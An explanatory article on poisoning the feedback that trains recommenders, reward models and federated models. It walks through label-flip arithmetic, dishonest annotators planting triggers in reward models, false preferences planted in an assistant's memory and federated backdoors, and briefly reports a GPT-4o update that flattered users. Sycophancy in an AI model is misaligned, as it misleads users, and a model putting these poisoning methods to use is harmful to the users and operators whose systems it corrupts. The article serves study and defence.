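# Poisoning the user feedback that trains personalized and shared AI models

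## How models learn from user preferences, and where false signals can enter

Preference poisoning means giving false or crafted feedback to a system that uses feedback to learn what people want. For example, an online shop recommends products based on past ratings, a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and an assistant stores the fact that its user is vegetarian and leaves meat out of its recipes. A *preference signal* is anything a system uses as evidence of what a user wants, such as a click, a vote or a remembered sentence. Most people send honest signals, but anyone with an account can send false ones, and sometimes people without an account can too.

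The harm a false signal can do depends on where it ends up. A *shared model* learns its parameters from many users' signals and serves all of those users. A *personalized model* has some part that is specific to one user, such as a few weights, a profile, or a memory. Researchers have attacked recommender systems and shared models many times but have rarely attacked a personalized reward model directly, so much of what we can conclude about personalized reward models is inferred from related systems.

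### Turning choices into scores

Models usually learn preferences from choices between two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the preference data behind the most popular language models. Products also collect preferences from their users. A chatbot may show two answers side by side, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each one. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, vote for one of two answers or declare a tie. Some early projects had labelers grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but training still used only which answer they preferred.

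The usual rule for turning such bits into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score r and sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The chance that users prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, the chance is even. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored answer has a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. At a gap of 1, the model therefore predicts that 27 in 100 honest votes will go to the lower-scored answer, and false votes can go unnoticed among them.

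A *reward model* learns these scores from data. According to Lambert, developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training then lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function in the formula above. A label flip reverses which answer counts as preferred but leaves both texts unchanged. Suppose the model already scores A one point above B, and an honest label prefers A. The size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly a label changes the gap, is 0.27 for an honest label, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a flipped label, which narrows it. One false label has about 2.7 times the effect of one honest label on the same pair. This ratio grows with the gap, so honest labels can maintain the gap only by outnumbering false ones.

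*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the reward model to train a language model. The developer first trains the language model to follow instructions, then collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developer adjusts the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. Lambert divides today's post-training into instruction tuning, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training mostly governs style and tastes that are hard to quantify. The last step of RLHF is attractive to an attacker because an error that enters through a few comparisons is applied to thousands of answers, most of which no person looks at.

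Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on user preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the RLHF objective and shows that its best solution has a closed form. This lets the reward be computed from the language model itself as β · log(π / π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the answer under the current and starting models, and β is a constant. The prompt term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, so training becomes a classification problem on pairs of answers. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with a larger weight the more strongly the model's ordering contradicts the label. A flipped label therefore gets nearly full weight when the model confidently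 orders the pair correctly.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe such data as cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons. The method takes the same log-ratio as DPO, subtracts a reference point (an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its start) and passes the difference through a logistic curve. Training pushes the result up for desirable answers and down for undesirable ones. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Because the curve flattens at both ends, an example whose label strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on training, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects against mislabeled data. It probably helps against careless raters, but an attacker who knows about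 the curve can choose examples near its steep middle, where they have more effect.

Votes from ordinary users do affect the weights of production models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding this behavior in check. The episode shows how user ratings can influence the behavior of a shared model, although no attack was involved.

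### Where a system keeps what is personal

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem with using a single shared score. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can give the majority's answer and disappoint 49% of users every time, or alternate between the two and disappoint everyone about half the time. To tell people apart, a system must store something about each of them, and existing systems store it in four places.

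Recommender systems store preferences in vectors, which are short lists of numbers. In a film recommender, for example, the ratings form a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, and nearly all of it is empty. The classic method gives each user and each film a vector, then fills each gap by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write this as P = WR, with the users' vectors stacked in W and the items' vectors in R. When an account rates a film, training adjusts the account's vector, which affects only that account's predictions, but it also adjusts the film's vector, which is used in predictions for every other user.

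Personalized reward models carry the same idea over to language. No table could have a column for every possible answer, so a neural network computes the answer's vector from its text. In the *reward-feature model* of Barreto and colleagues, the score that user u gives an answer is

r = w_u · φ(prompt, answer).

Here φ is the shared network, which turns any prompt and answer into a list of features, and w_u holds one weight per feature for that user. Training learns both the features and the raters' weights from comparisons labeled with anonymous rater numbers, so nobody has to name the features. When a new user arrives, the system freezes φ and fits only w_u, which is ordinary logistic regression and needs little data. The main tests used simulated people, each defined by thirteen likes and dislikes about measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten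 comparisons per new user, the model predicted about 70% of their choices correctly, and it adapted well with thirty.

For example, a model might describe each answer by two features, brevity and thoroughness. Someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. Answer A is short, with features (0.9, 0.2). Answer B is long and careful, with features (0.1, 0.8). Ana's weights on the two features are (2, 1), and Ben's are (1, 3).

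| | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | +1 | A, 73% |
| Ben (1, 3) | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5 | −1 | B, 73% |
| Average of both (1.5, 2) | 1.35 + 0.4 = 1.75 | 0.15 + 1.6 = 1.75 | 0 | even |

The answers have the same features for both people, but their rankings are reversed. A single model with the average weights would score the answers equally. An attacker who adds enough false comparisons to Ana's record can move her weights toward Ben's without changing Ben's scores, whereas corrupting φ would change both users' scores.

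*LoRe*, from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, has nearly the same architecture. Its shared part, called a reward basis, is a set of scoring functions that are combined using different weights for each user. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the basis needs a function that favors short answers to represent a user who dislikes long ones. For a new user, the model again learns only that user's weights, with the basis frozen. Bose and colleagues tested it on PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. For 643 new users, with fewer than four comparisons each on average, it correctly predicted 71% of choices, compared with 61% for a reward model without personalization.

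Other studies don't always find such gains. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) treats shared features with per-user weights as the standard design in this field, but cites studies in which plain reward models often match or beat personalized ones. For the best learning rates, Kang's theorem requires users diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change which answer ranks first. Barreto and colleagues derive an error bound that, for a fixed number of comparisons, is smallest when each comparison comes from a different rater. The bound assumes that raters answer honestly, but collecting one comparison per rater leaves the operator with almost no history by which to judge any one account.

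In federated learning, users' devices, or clients, train on their own data and send changes in the model's parameters to a server, which combines them (by averaging, say, or by a rule that limits extreme contributions) and sends back a new shared model. Personalized versions can keep some parameters on the device. An *adapter*, a small trainable add-on to a large frozen model, is easy to split this way because it usually consists of two thin matrices multiplied together. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) share one matrix among all users and give each user a separate copy of the other. This method predicted 74.65% of choices between Reddit summaries, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. They point to a similar federated design, FedSA-LoRA, in which one matrix holds general knowledge and the other holds knowledge specific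 to the client.

The last place is plain text. An assistant can keep a profile or a list of remembered facts and read it before answering, without changing any parameters. Barreto and colleagues tried something similar by putting ten of a user's ranked examples into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Both predicted the user's other choices no better than chance, though these models date from 2024 and the simulated tastes were odd. A stated preference ("keep it short") is far easier for a model to apply than one it must infer from ten rankings. A person can also read the text and delete a false line, which isn't possible with a weight vector. But one sentence may be enough to plant a false memory, whereas distorting the weights takes a series of false choices.

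### Who attacks, and with what

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects to loose use of the word "poisoning" because the thing poisoned may be alignment data, a retrieved document or a stored memory. It also distinguishes the part of the system an attacker touches from the attacker's capabilities. NIST, the US standards institute, provides a widely available vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For preference signals, it helps to divide capability into what the attacker can access and how much of it.

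An attacker who can only rate or click on what the system already offers has the weakest kind of access. One who also writes the prompts can do much more. Language models learn from a prompt and its answer together, so the choice of prompt determines where the model's behavior will change, and a well-designed prompt can elicit the answer the attacker wants to reward.

An attacker with access to the labels can falsify them while working as a paid annotator or alter the records afterward. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the internal features of reward models, simulated such an attacker by flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the preference labels. The annotator route is realistic because, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) observes, developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an adversary could become one.

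A malicious client in a federated system has more freedom than any of these attackers. It is supposed to send model updates computed by training on a user's behavior, but it can send updates that no behavior would produce. Other attackers submit no feedback at all. They put text in a web page or document and wait for someone's assistant to read it and store it as that person's preference. An attacker may also combine several routes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes an adversary who begins as an ordinary user, plants a page, waits for a system to retrieve it, and uses the resulting behavior to gain further access.

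An attacker's knowledge can range from the system's visible outputs alone to its full parameters. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that an attacker who has the parameters can treat the choice of poison as a nested optimization problem, searching for data that would make a model trained on them do what the attacker wants. Results that assume this much knowledge give an upper estimate of the danger and may reveal little about what an outsider with only a user account could do. Research on recommenders has often assumed that attackers know more than they realistically would. *Spattack* (2025), which studies federated recommenders, criticizes earlier attacks for assuming access to all or much of the users' interaction history, which in practice is sparse, scattered and private.

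*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* also distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which falsify labels, from clean-label attacks, which do not. A flipped comparison seems to be a dirty-label attack, but the distinction is less firm for preferences than for pictures of cats, since no outside fact settles whether a person really preferred the longer answer. Lambert notes that even in honest data, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong. An operator looking for false labels therefore has little to compare them with except other people's labels, and in a personalized system those are expected to differ.

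An attacker's budget can be measured as the number of poisoned examples or as their share of all the data. The dataset that Barreto and colleagues trained on has 60,829 comparisons, so three false ones make up about 0.005% of it. A new user's weights may be based on only thirty comparisons, and three false ones would make up 10% of those. This suggests that the personal part of a model takes far fewer false comparisons to corrupt than the shared part. However, an attacker can reach the shared part from any account, while reaching the personal part usually requires access to the victim's account or to something the victim's assistant will read. The counts alone also don't establish which part is easier to corrupt, because some examples change the model more than others, as the flipped label did above.

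Poisoning attacks can be untargeted, making a model worse in general, or targeted, seeking a particular change. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) takes this distinction from older work on classifiers. In recommenders, targeted attacks usually promote an item, as in *IndirectAD* (2025). *Spattack* considers promotion more harmful in practice than general degradation because it can bias what people see without anyone noticing, whereas people tend to notice when a whole service gets worse. A *backdoor* is even harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so ordinary evaluations can miss it. Any of these attacks may be aimed at one user, a group or everyone.

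The table places nine cases on these axes. The column after the name shows which part of the system the false signals change.

| Case | What changes | What the attacker supplies | Knowledge | Unit of budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake profiles in a recommender | User and item vectors | Ratings or clicks | From almost none to the full interaction history | Fake accounts | Promote an item to many users |
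| Backdoors in personalized federated learning | Shared parameters that feed each client's own model | Model updates | The shared model, which clients receive | Malicious clients | Backdoor in other clients' models |
| Malicious participants in federated recommenders and language models | Shared parameters | Model updates | The shared model; little about other users' data | Malicious clients | Promote items or degrade the model, for a group or for everyone |
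| Hidden triggers from dishonest annotators | Shared reward model | Prompts and labels | The annotation task | Poisoned comparisons | Backdoor for everyone |
| Chosen label flips | Shared reward model or language model | Labels only | The dataset, sometimes a model to rank its pairs | Flipped labels | Degrade or steer answers for everyone |
| One user with a thumbs-up button | Shared language model | Prompts and votes | The model's visible answers | Votes from one account | Spread chosen content or behavior to everyone |
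| Rigged votes on public AI rankings | Published scores of models | Prompts and votes | A guess at which model wrote which answer | Votes | Promote or demote a model |
| Dishonest answers among people who disagree | Reward model shared by all participants | Comparisons | The attacker's own preferences, perhaps others' | Dishonest participants | Pull the model toward one person or group |
| False preferences in an assistant's memory | Text profile or memory | Documents the assistant reads | How the assistant saves memories | Planted texts | Steer answers to one user |

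## Fake user profiles that promote an item in a recommender system

Research on false preference signals began with recommender systems. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) used "shill" for an account that joins a system to vouch for an item and mislead other users. It cites examples from business. In June 2001, Sony Pictures admitted promoting films with quotes from nonexistent critics, and some eBay members were buying good feedback from others.

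Lam and Riedl, whose group at the University of Minnesota ran the film recommender MovieLens, tested attacks on a dataset taken from it. Their attacker could open accounts and rate films but knew nothing about individual users. A *random* profile gives films random ratings around the overall average of 3.6 stars. An *average* profile gives each film a random rating around that film's own average, which MovieLens and some other sites display. Both profiles give five stars to the film the attacker wants to promote. A year later, *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, described the *bandwagon* profile, which gives the highest rating to the promoted item and a few best-sellers. So many people have rated the best-sellers that the profile resembles many users. The attacker needs no data from the site to build it.

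### How a few profiles change one person's list

Collaborative filtering predicts what someone will like from other people's ratings. The user-based version finds users whose past ratings correlate with that person's, then averages their ratings of each film the person hasn't seen. In the made-up example below, the system uses up to three of the most similar users and ignores anyone with a negative correlation. Carla hasn't seen film 5 or film 6, and an attacker wants to promote film 6.

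| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 | Film 6 | Correlation with Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | – | |
| Dev | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Eli | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Faye | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −1.00 |
| Three fake accounts, each | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.95 |

Before the attack, only Dev and Eli count as similar to Carla. Their average rating is 4.5 for film 5 and 1.5 for film 6, so the system recommends film 5. The attacker then adds three average profiles, each of which gives film 6 five stars and films 1 to 5 their average ratings, rounded. These profiles are now the three most similar to Carla. The system predicts that she would give film 6 a 5 and film 5 a 4, so film 6 moves to the top of her list.

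The attacker didn't need to know anything about Carla. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a profile made of averages can match her better than real people with similar tastes do. The fake profiles would not influence the recommendation list of someone who shares Faye's tastes, because they correlate negatively with Faye's profile.

Lam and Riedl's full experiment had 7,463 users, 3,404 films and about a million ratings. They promoted 22 films and counted how many appeared among each user's first 40 recommendations, since half of all MovieLens recommendation searches ended by that point. Adding 100 fake "average" profiles raised the mean number of promoted films in a user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5. The system's average prediction error rose by only about 0.02 stars, so an operator who monitored overall accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

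The number of accounts understates the effort this attack took. The 100 fake accounts were 1.3% of all accounts but supplied a quarter of all ratings, because each one rated every film, while real users had rated an average of 134.

The item-based version of collaborative filtering was much harder to manipulate. It finds films that the same people rated alike, then makes predictions from a user's own ratings of similar films. Fake accounts can add ratings to a film, but they can't change its ratings from real users. Lam and Riedl's strongest attempt at promotion raised the number of promoted films per recommendation list only from 0.24 to about 0.8.

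Mobasher and colleagues avoided this problem with a *segmented* profile, which, unlike an average profile, concentrates its effect on one group of users. Suppose a writer wants to promote her children's fantasy book to Harry Potter fans. Her fake accounts give the highest rating to her book and the Harry Potter books, and the lowest to everything else. Her book's ratings then resemble those of the Harry Potter books, so the system recommends it to their fans.

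### A bridge to the target item

Recommenders that use vectors also learn to associate items that the same accounts choose. *IndirectAD* uses this to let an attacker use fewer fake accounts. According to the paper, earlier attacks typically needed more than 1% of a platform's accounts to have a noticeable effect, or more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. *IndirectAD* tests attacks with 0.1% and 0.05%, or 1,000 and 500 accounts on the same platform.

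Promoting a target item directly is difficult when it has little to do with what the intended users like. The attacker therefore looks for a *trigger item* that is easier to get recommended to those users, and makes fake accounts choose both items. As the recommender learns to suggest the trigger item more often, it also suggests the target. The trigger item only connects the target to the users' existing tastes and doesn't activate hidden behavior, as the trigger in a backdoor does.

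The attacker first trains a substitute recommender on data from the same platform, such as a public dataset. In the experiments the attacker had half of each dataset and didn't know which model the platform used. For each candidate trigger item, the attacker runs one round of optimization to promote it in the substitute, and keeps the item for which the loss falls furthest. The attacker then creates fake profiles that contain both items and repeatedly adjusts their other choices to minimize

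α · L_target + (1 − α) · L_trigger,

where each L is low when the substitute recommends that item to the intended users. The main experiments set α to 0.5. In a separate test, values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results, which fits the idea that promoting either item also promotes the other.

The table gives results with fake accounts at 0.05%. Each cell lists the percentages of intended users who had the target item in their top 20 with no attack, with direct promotion, and with a trigger item. The three recommenders are a matrix-factorization model (WRMF) and two neural networks (ItemAE and Mult-VAE).

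| Dataset | Users | Fake accounts | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 5 | 0 / 0 / 0.381 | 0 / 0 / 0.095 | 0 / 0 / 0.476 |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 4 | 0.013 / 0.013 / 0.029 | 0.017 / 0.014 / 0.021 | 0.076 / 0.062 / 0.168 |
| Steam (games) | 31,971 | 7 | 0 / 0 / 0.826 | 0 / 0.118 / 0.236 | 0 / 0 / 0.118 |
| MovieLens | 6,040 | 1 | 5.82 / 5.36 / 6.20 | 5.57 / 5.57 / 5.99 | 7.04 / 6.72 / 7.25 |

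The trigger item gave better results than direct promotion in all twelve combinations, but the comparison covers only one direct method, published in 2020. Most of the gains are tiny. Every Books figure in the main results is a whole multiple of 0.0952%, or one in 1,050, which suggests that the intended group had about 1,050 people, so 0.381% would be four people. The MovieLens gains may be noise, because the rate for WRMF without any attack was 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in another, a larger difference than the 0.38 points that the attack added.

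Still, five accounts got the book shown to four people, while direct promotion reached nobody. One reason may be that the system has little data about each book. The Books dataset averages about eight interactions per book, compared with about 230 per film in MovieLens, so five accounts can supply a large part of the data on a book, though the target was more popular than most.

The choice of trigger item also affected exposure. On Books with WRMF, the full method reached 0.381%, while a simpler rule that chose an item ranked higher for the intended users than for everyone else reached 0.098%. Exposure also depended on the intended users having similar histories. It fell from 0.381% to 0.012% when the attacker aimed at a random third of all users instead.

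None of these experiments used a personalized reward model, but a similar attack could conceivably target the shared features of one, such as the reward-feature model. Fake accounts could answer most comparisons as a certain group of users would, but always prefer answers that mention a certain brand. Training might then merge the group's taste and the brand into one feature, so that a real group member's honest answers would also raise her predicted preference for the brand. This would probably take more fake data than promoting a book, because comparisons of many different texts shape each feature.

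### Adding written reviews

Some recommenders use the text of reviews as well as star ratings. RAGAN, an attack that Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, creates fake accounts that leave both. It starts from the profiles of real users who bought similar products, uses a neural network to vary them, and adds a top rating for the target item. Gemini 1.5 Flash then writes a review to match each rating. The model is given the product's picture and description, three real reviews with the same star rating, and a randomly chosen style, such as that of a price-conscious buyer. RAGAN tunes the profiles with the help of a substitute recommender that takes reviews as input and a detector meant to distinguish the fake accounts from real ones.

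The tests used small datasets from Amazon and Yelp, with fake accounts at 3% of users. In the musical instruments dataset, that was about 43 accounts among 1,429 users. With these accounts added, the recommender WRMF put the target item in the top ten for 63% of users who hadn't already rated it. Random profiles reached 26%, and R-Trojan, an earlier attack that wrote its reviews with GPT-2, reached 55%. Against DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses review text, about seven accounts raised exposure from zero to 33%. These percentages aren't comparable with those in *IndirectAD*, because the catalog had only 900 products and the attacker controlled a larger share of accounts.

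Better reviews made the attack on WRMF more effective, even though WRMF does not use reviews. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that finds real reviews to use as examples, exposure fell from 63% to 56%. This is probably because the attacker tunes the ratings with a substitute model that does take reviews as input, so better text leads to better-chosen ratings.

The evidence that RAGAN evades detection is weaker. Yang and colleagues plotted their own detector's representations of real and fake accounts, and the two groups overlapped, but they had trained the attack to fool that detector. They did not test an independent one, arguing that existing detectors look only at ratings, although they could have run such a detector on the ratings alone. They also found that RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than R-Trojan's, meaning that the text was more predictable to a language model. This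 indicates fluent writing, but some detection tools treat high predictability as a sign of machine-written text.

### How operators look for fake profiles

The earliest detectors examined each account separately. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) describes measures such as how far an account's ratings lie from each item's average and how many items it has rated. They can catch crude random profiles but do poorly against attackers who match the normal distribution of ratings. They may also flag honest people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalization.

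Other detectors compare accounts with one another. An attacker who reuses a template leaves a cluster of nearly identical profiles. In a network linking users to the items they rate, accounts that all rate the same few items can stand out even when each account looks normal. Timing is another clue, because campaigns often add many ratings in a short time. Where users write reviews, a detector can also measure how much an account's text differs from typical reviews.

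Text analysis can't help on a site that only collects ratings, network analysis without timestamps misses bursts, and classifiers trained on known attacks often fail on new ones. Swarup and colleagues combine network structure, timing and text in one detector and report better results than three older methods. Their scores deserve caution because the average false-alarm rate for each type of attack is identical to three decimal places on four very different datasets. Even if the rates are right, the detector would wrongly flag 4.4% of real users when looking for accounts run by a language model. With five such accounts for every 1,000 real users, it would flag 44 real users and catch at most five fakes.

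Attackers have responded by making fake accounts more varied. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, to generate profiles, and adds a training term that pushes the profiles to differ from one another. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which a coordinating program runs a group of AI agents and slows the campaign when the platform seems to be filtering their ratings.

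Avoiding detection can make an attack less effective. *IndirectAD* measures detection by the chance that a detector rates a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple detector that checks which items appear together scored 0.72 when every fake profile contained both the trigger item and the target. When only 30% of the profiles contained both, the score fell to 0.61, about the same as for direct promotion, but the target's exposure fell from 0.74% to 0.40%.

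An older network-based detector, Catch the Black Sheep, scored no higher than 0.22 in the same paper. A score that far below 0.5 means it consistently rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones, so reversing its ranking would give a score of at least 0.78. An operator who noticed this could use the reversed ranking, at least until the attacker changed the profiles.

### Fake engagement on real platforms

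Amazon reports that it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025. For 2024, it reported more than 275 million and said its systems check signals such as links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history. Public research datasets generally lack sign-in records and links between accounts, so tests on them may underestimate what a platform can detect.

Romania's 2024 presidential election led TikTok to disclose unusually detailed figures on fake accounts and engagement. TikTok (2024) reported that between December 5 and 14 it prevented 4,415,720 fake likes in the country and removed 92,958 fake accounts. It also found a network of 4,453 accounts, operating from Turkey, that promoted the party AUR and, to a lesser extent, the independent candidate Călin Georgescu. In 2025 TikTok disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to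 post comments supporting the same party and candidate, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

Romania's constitutional court annulled the election, citing multiple irregularities. The European Commission then opened an investigation that covers TikTok's recommender systems (Fortune, 2024), which was still open in January 2026.

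In a November 2024 statement that Playtech (2024) reproduced, TikTok said it had found no evidence of a covert influence operation around the election in the preceding weeks. But in early December it announced that it had disrupted a network of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) considers that network small compared with the broader coordinated activity, which reportedly included payments to influencers.

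These cases differ from laboratory studies, in which researchers usually add a few fake profiles to a fixed dataset, retrain the recommender and count how many users see the target item. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that a real attacker would also have to get past registration limits, bot detection and checks for unnatural timing. But real attackers aren't limited to a handful of accounts. VSquare, an investigative outlet, found 100,000 TikTok likes on sale for 236 euros. At that price, an attacker can afford to have most of them blocked. Cheap fake accounts could also help someone rig votes on a public AI ranking.

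Laboratory studies measure how much an attack changes recommendations, but they use small systems with few defenses. Platforms, by contrast, mostly publish the number of likes, reviews and accounts they stopped. TikTok's totals show that people tried to manipulate its signals on a large scale, but not how many Romanians saw a video because of fake likes that got through.

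## Backdoors in personalized federated learning

A malicious client in a federated system can do more than a fake account in a recommender, which can only rate or click. The client can train its copy of the model on examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer, then send the result to the server, which never sees the training data. In a personalized system, honest clients then adapt the shared model to their own data. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether this adaptation protects these clients from backdoors in the shared part of the model.

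### How one client can outweigh the others

Most federated systems use federated averaging, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). In each round, the server picks a group of clients. Each client returns an update, which is its trained parameters minus the ones it received. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the shared model.

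With ten clients of equal weight, averaging shrinks a malicious client's update to a tenth of its size. In the model-replacement attack, which Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues published in 2020, the attacker compensates by scaling up the update before sending it. Suppose nine honest clients each send 0.1 for some parameter, and the attacker wants the average to be 0.59. The attacker sends 5, because (9 × 0.1 + 5) / 10 = 0.59. By doing the same for every parameter, the attacker can replace the shared model with a backdoored one in very few rounds. The attack works best late in training, when honest updates are small and barely change the result.

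However, an update this large is easy to notice. The median of the ten values is 0.1 with or without the attacker. A server can use the median or another robust aggregation rule instead of the average, but each rule depends on an assumption about how malicious updates differ from honest ones.

| Rule | What the server does | Result in the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 0.1 | Most clients are honest, and their values lie close together |
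| Trimmed mean | Drops the k highest and k lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest | 0.1 with k = 1 | There are at most k attackers, and their values are extreme |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks any update longer than a limit, then averages | 0.11 with a limit of 0.2 | An update must be large to do harm |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbors | 0.1 | Honest updates lie close together, and the server can guess the number of attackers |
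| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients whose updates point in similar directions | – | Attackers' updates resemble one another more than honest ones do |

FoolsGold compares the directions of whole updates, so an example with a single parameter can't illustrate it. It also doesn't protect against a lone attacker, because there are no accomplices sending similar updates. Multi-Krum, a common variant of Krum, selects several updates that lie close to others and averages them.

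Several of these assumptions become weaker when users differ. If two of the nine honest clients have unusual tastes and send 1 instead of 0.1, the honest average rises to 0.3 but the median stays at 0.1, so the shared model learns nothing from these two clients. A rule that limits the influence of unusual updates can exclude the people who most need personalization. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also warn that differences between clients' data undermine robust aggregation.

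Attackers can also make their updates look ordinary. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that first identifies the layers that contribute most to a backdoor's success and then attacks through them. In federated learning without personalization, it succeeded up to 97% of the time and got past modern defenses.

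### Why private layers seemed to stop backdoors

In some personalized methods, clients share the whole model, and each then adjusts its own copy. In others, clients share only certain layers. In FedRep, for example, clients share the layers that turn an image into a list of features, but each keeps its own classifier, the last layer, which turns those features into a label. In FedBN, clients share everything except the batch-normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network.

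*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested six personalized methods against four backdoor attacks. The tests used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters. One client out of 100 or 200 was malicious. It took part in every tenth round and could change its training data but not tamper with its update directly.

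With federated averaging, the strongest attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on the larger of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most methods that shared the whole model did no better. But FedRep kept the success rate of this attack below 20% and those of the other three attacks below 10%. FedBN kept the success rates of all four attacks below 20% on the larger network.

One possible explanation is that local training overwrites the trigger, since honest clients' data never contain it. *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. But Qin and colleagues found that when clients fine-tuned their copies of a fully shared model on honest data, the attack's success rate did not fall, even after 50 passes through the data.

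In FedRep, the shared layers had learned the trigger. Images that contained it had similar features and formed their own cluster. The attack failed because honest clients had trained their private classifiers only on clean images, so those classifiers did not learn to connect that cluster with the attacker's label.

Qin and colleagues turned this into a defense called Simple-Tuning. After federated training ends, each client resets its classifier to random values and retrains it on local data, leaving the other layers unchanged. On the smaller network, this lowered the strongest attack's success rate from 76.7% to 13.8%. Retraining the classifier without resetting it left the rate at 77.1%. On the larger network, Simple-Tuning lowered the rate only from 97.5% to 47.2%, so the trigger's features alone were often enough to mislead a new classifier.

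### Attacks that get past the private layers

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that works even if honest clients' classifiers learn nothing about the trigger. A malicious client first trains its whole model on clean images, so that its classifier resembles those of honest clients. It then freezes the classifier and trains only the shared layers on images with the trigger, until those images produce the features of the attacker's chosen class. Honest clients' classifiers will then label images with the trigger as that class. Because honest classifiers vary, the attacker also adds random noise to its own classifier during training, which favors features that work with many classifiers.

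The main experiments used FedPer, which keeps classifiers private like FedRep, with 50 clients, two of them malicious. BapFL succeeded 94% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits), 81% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 59% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who did nothing but train on poisoned data succeeded 14% of the time on MNIST. Without the added noise, BapFL's success rates on the three datasets fell to 78%, 72% and 49%, so freezing the classifier accounted for most of its success.

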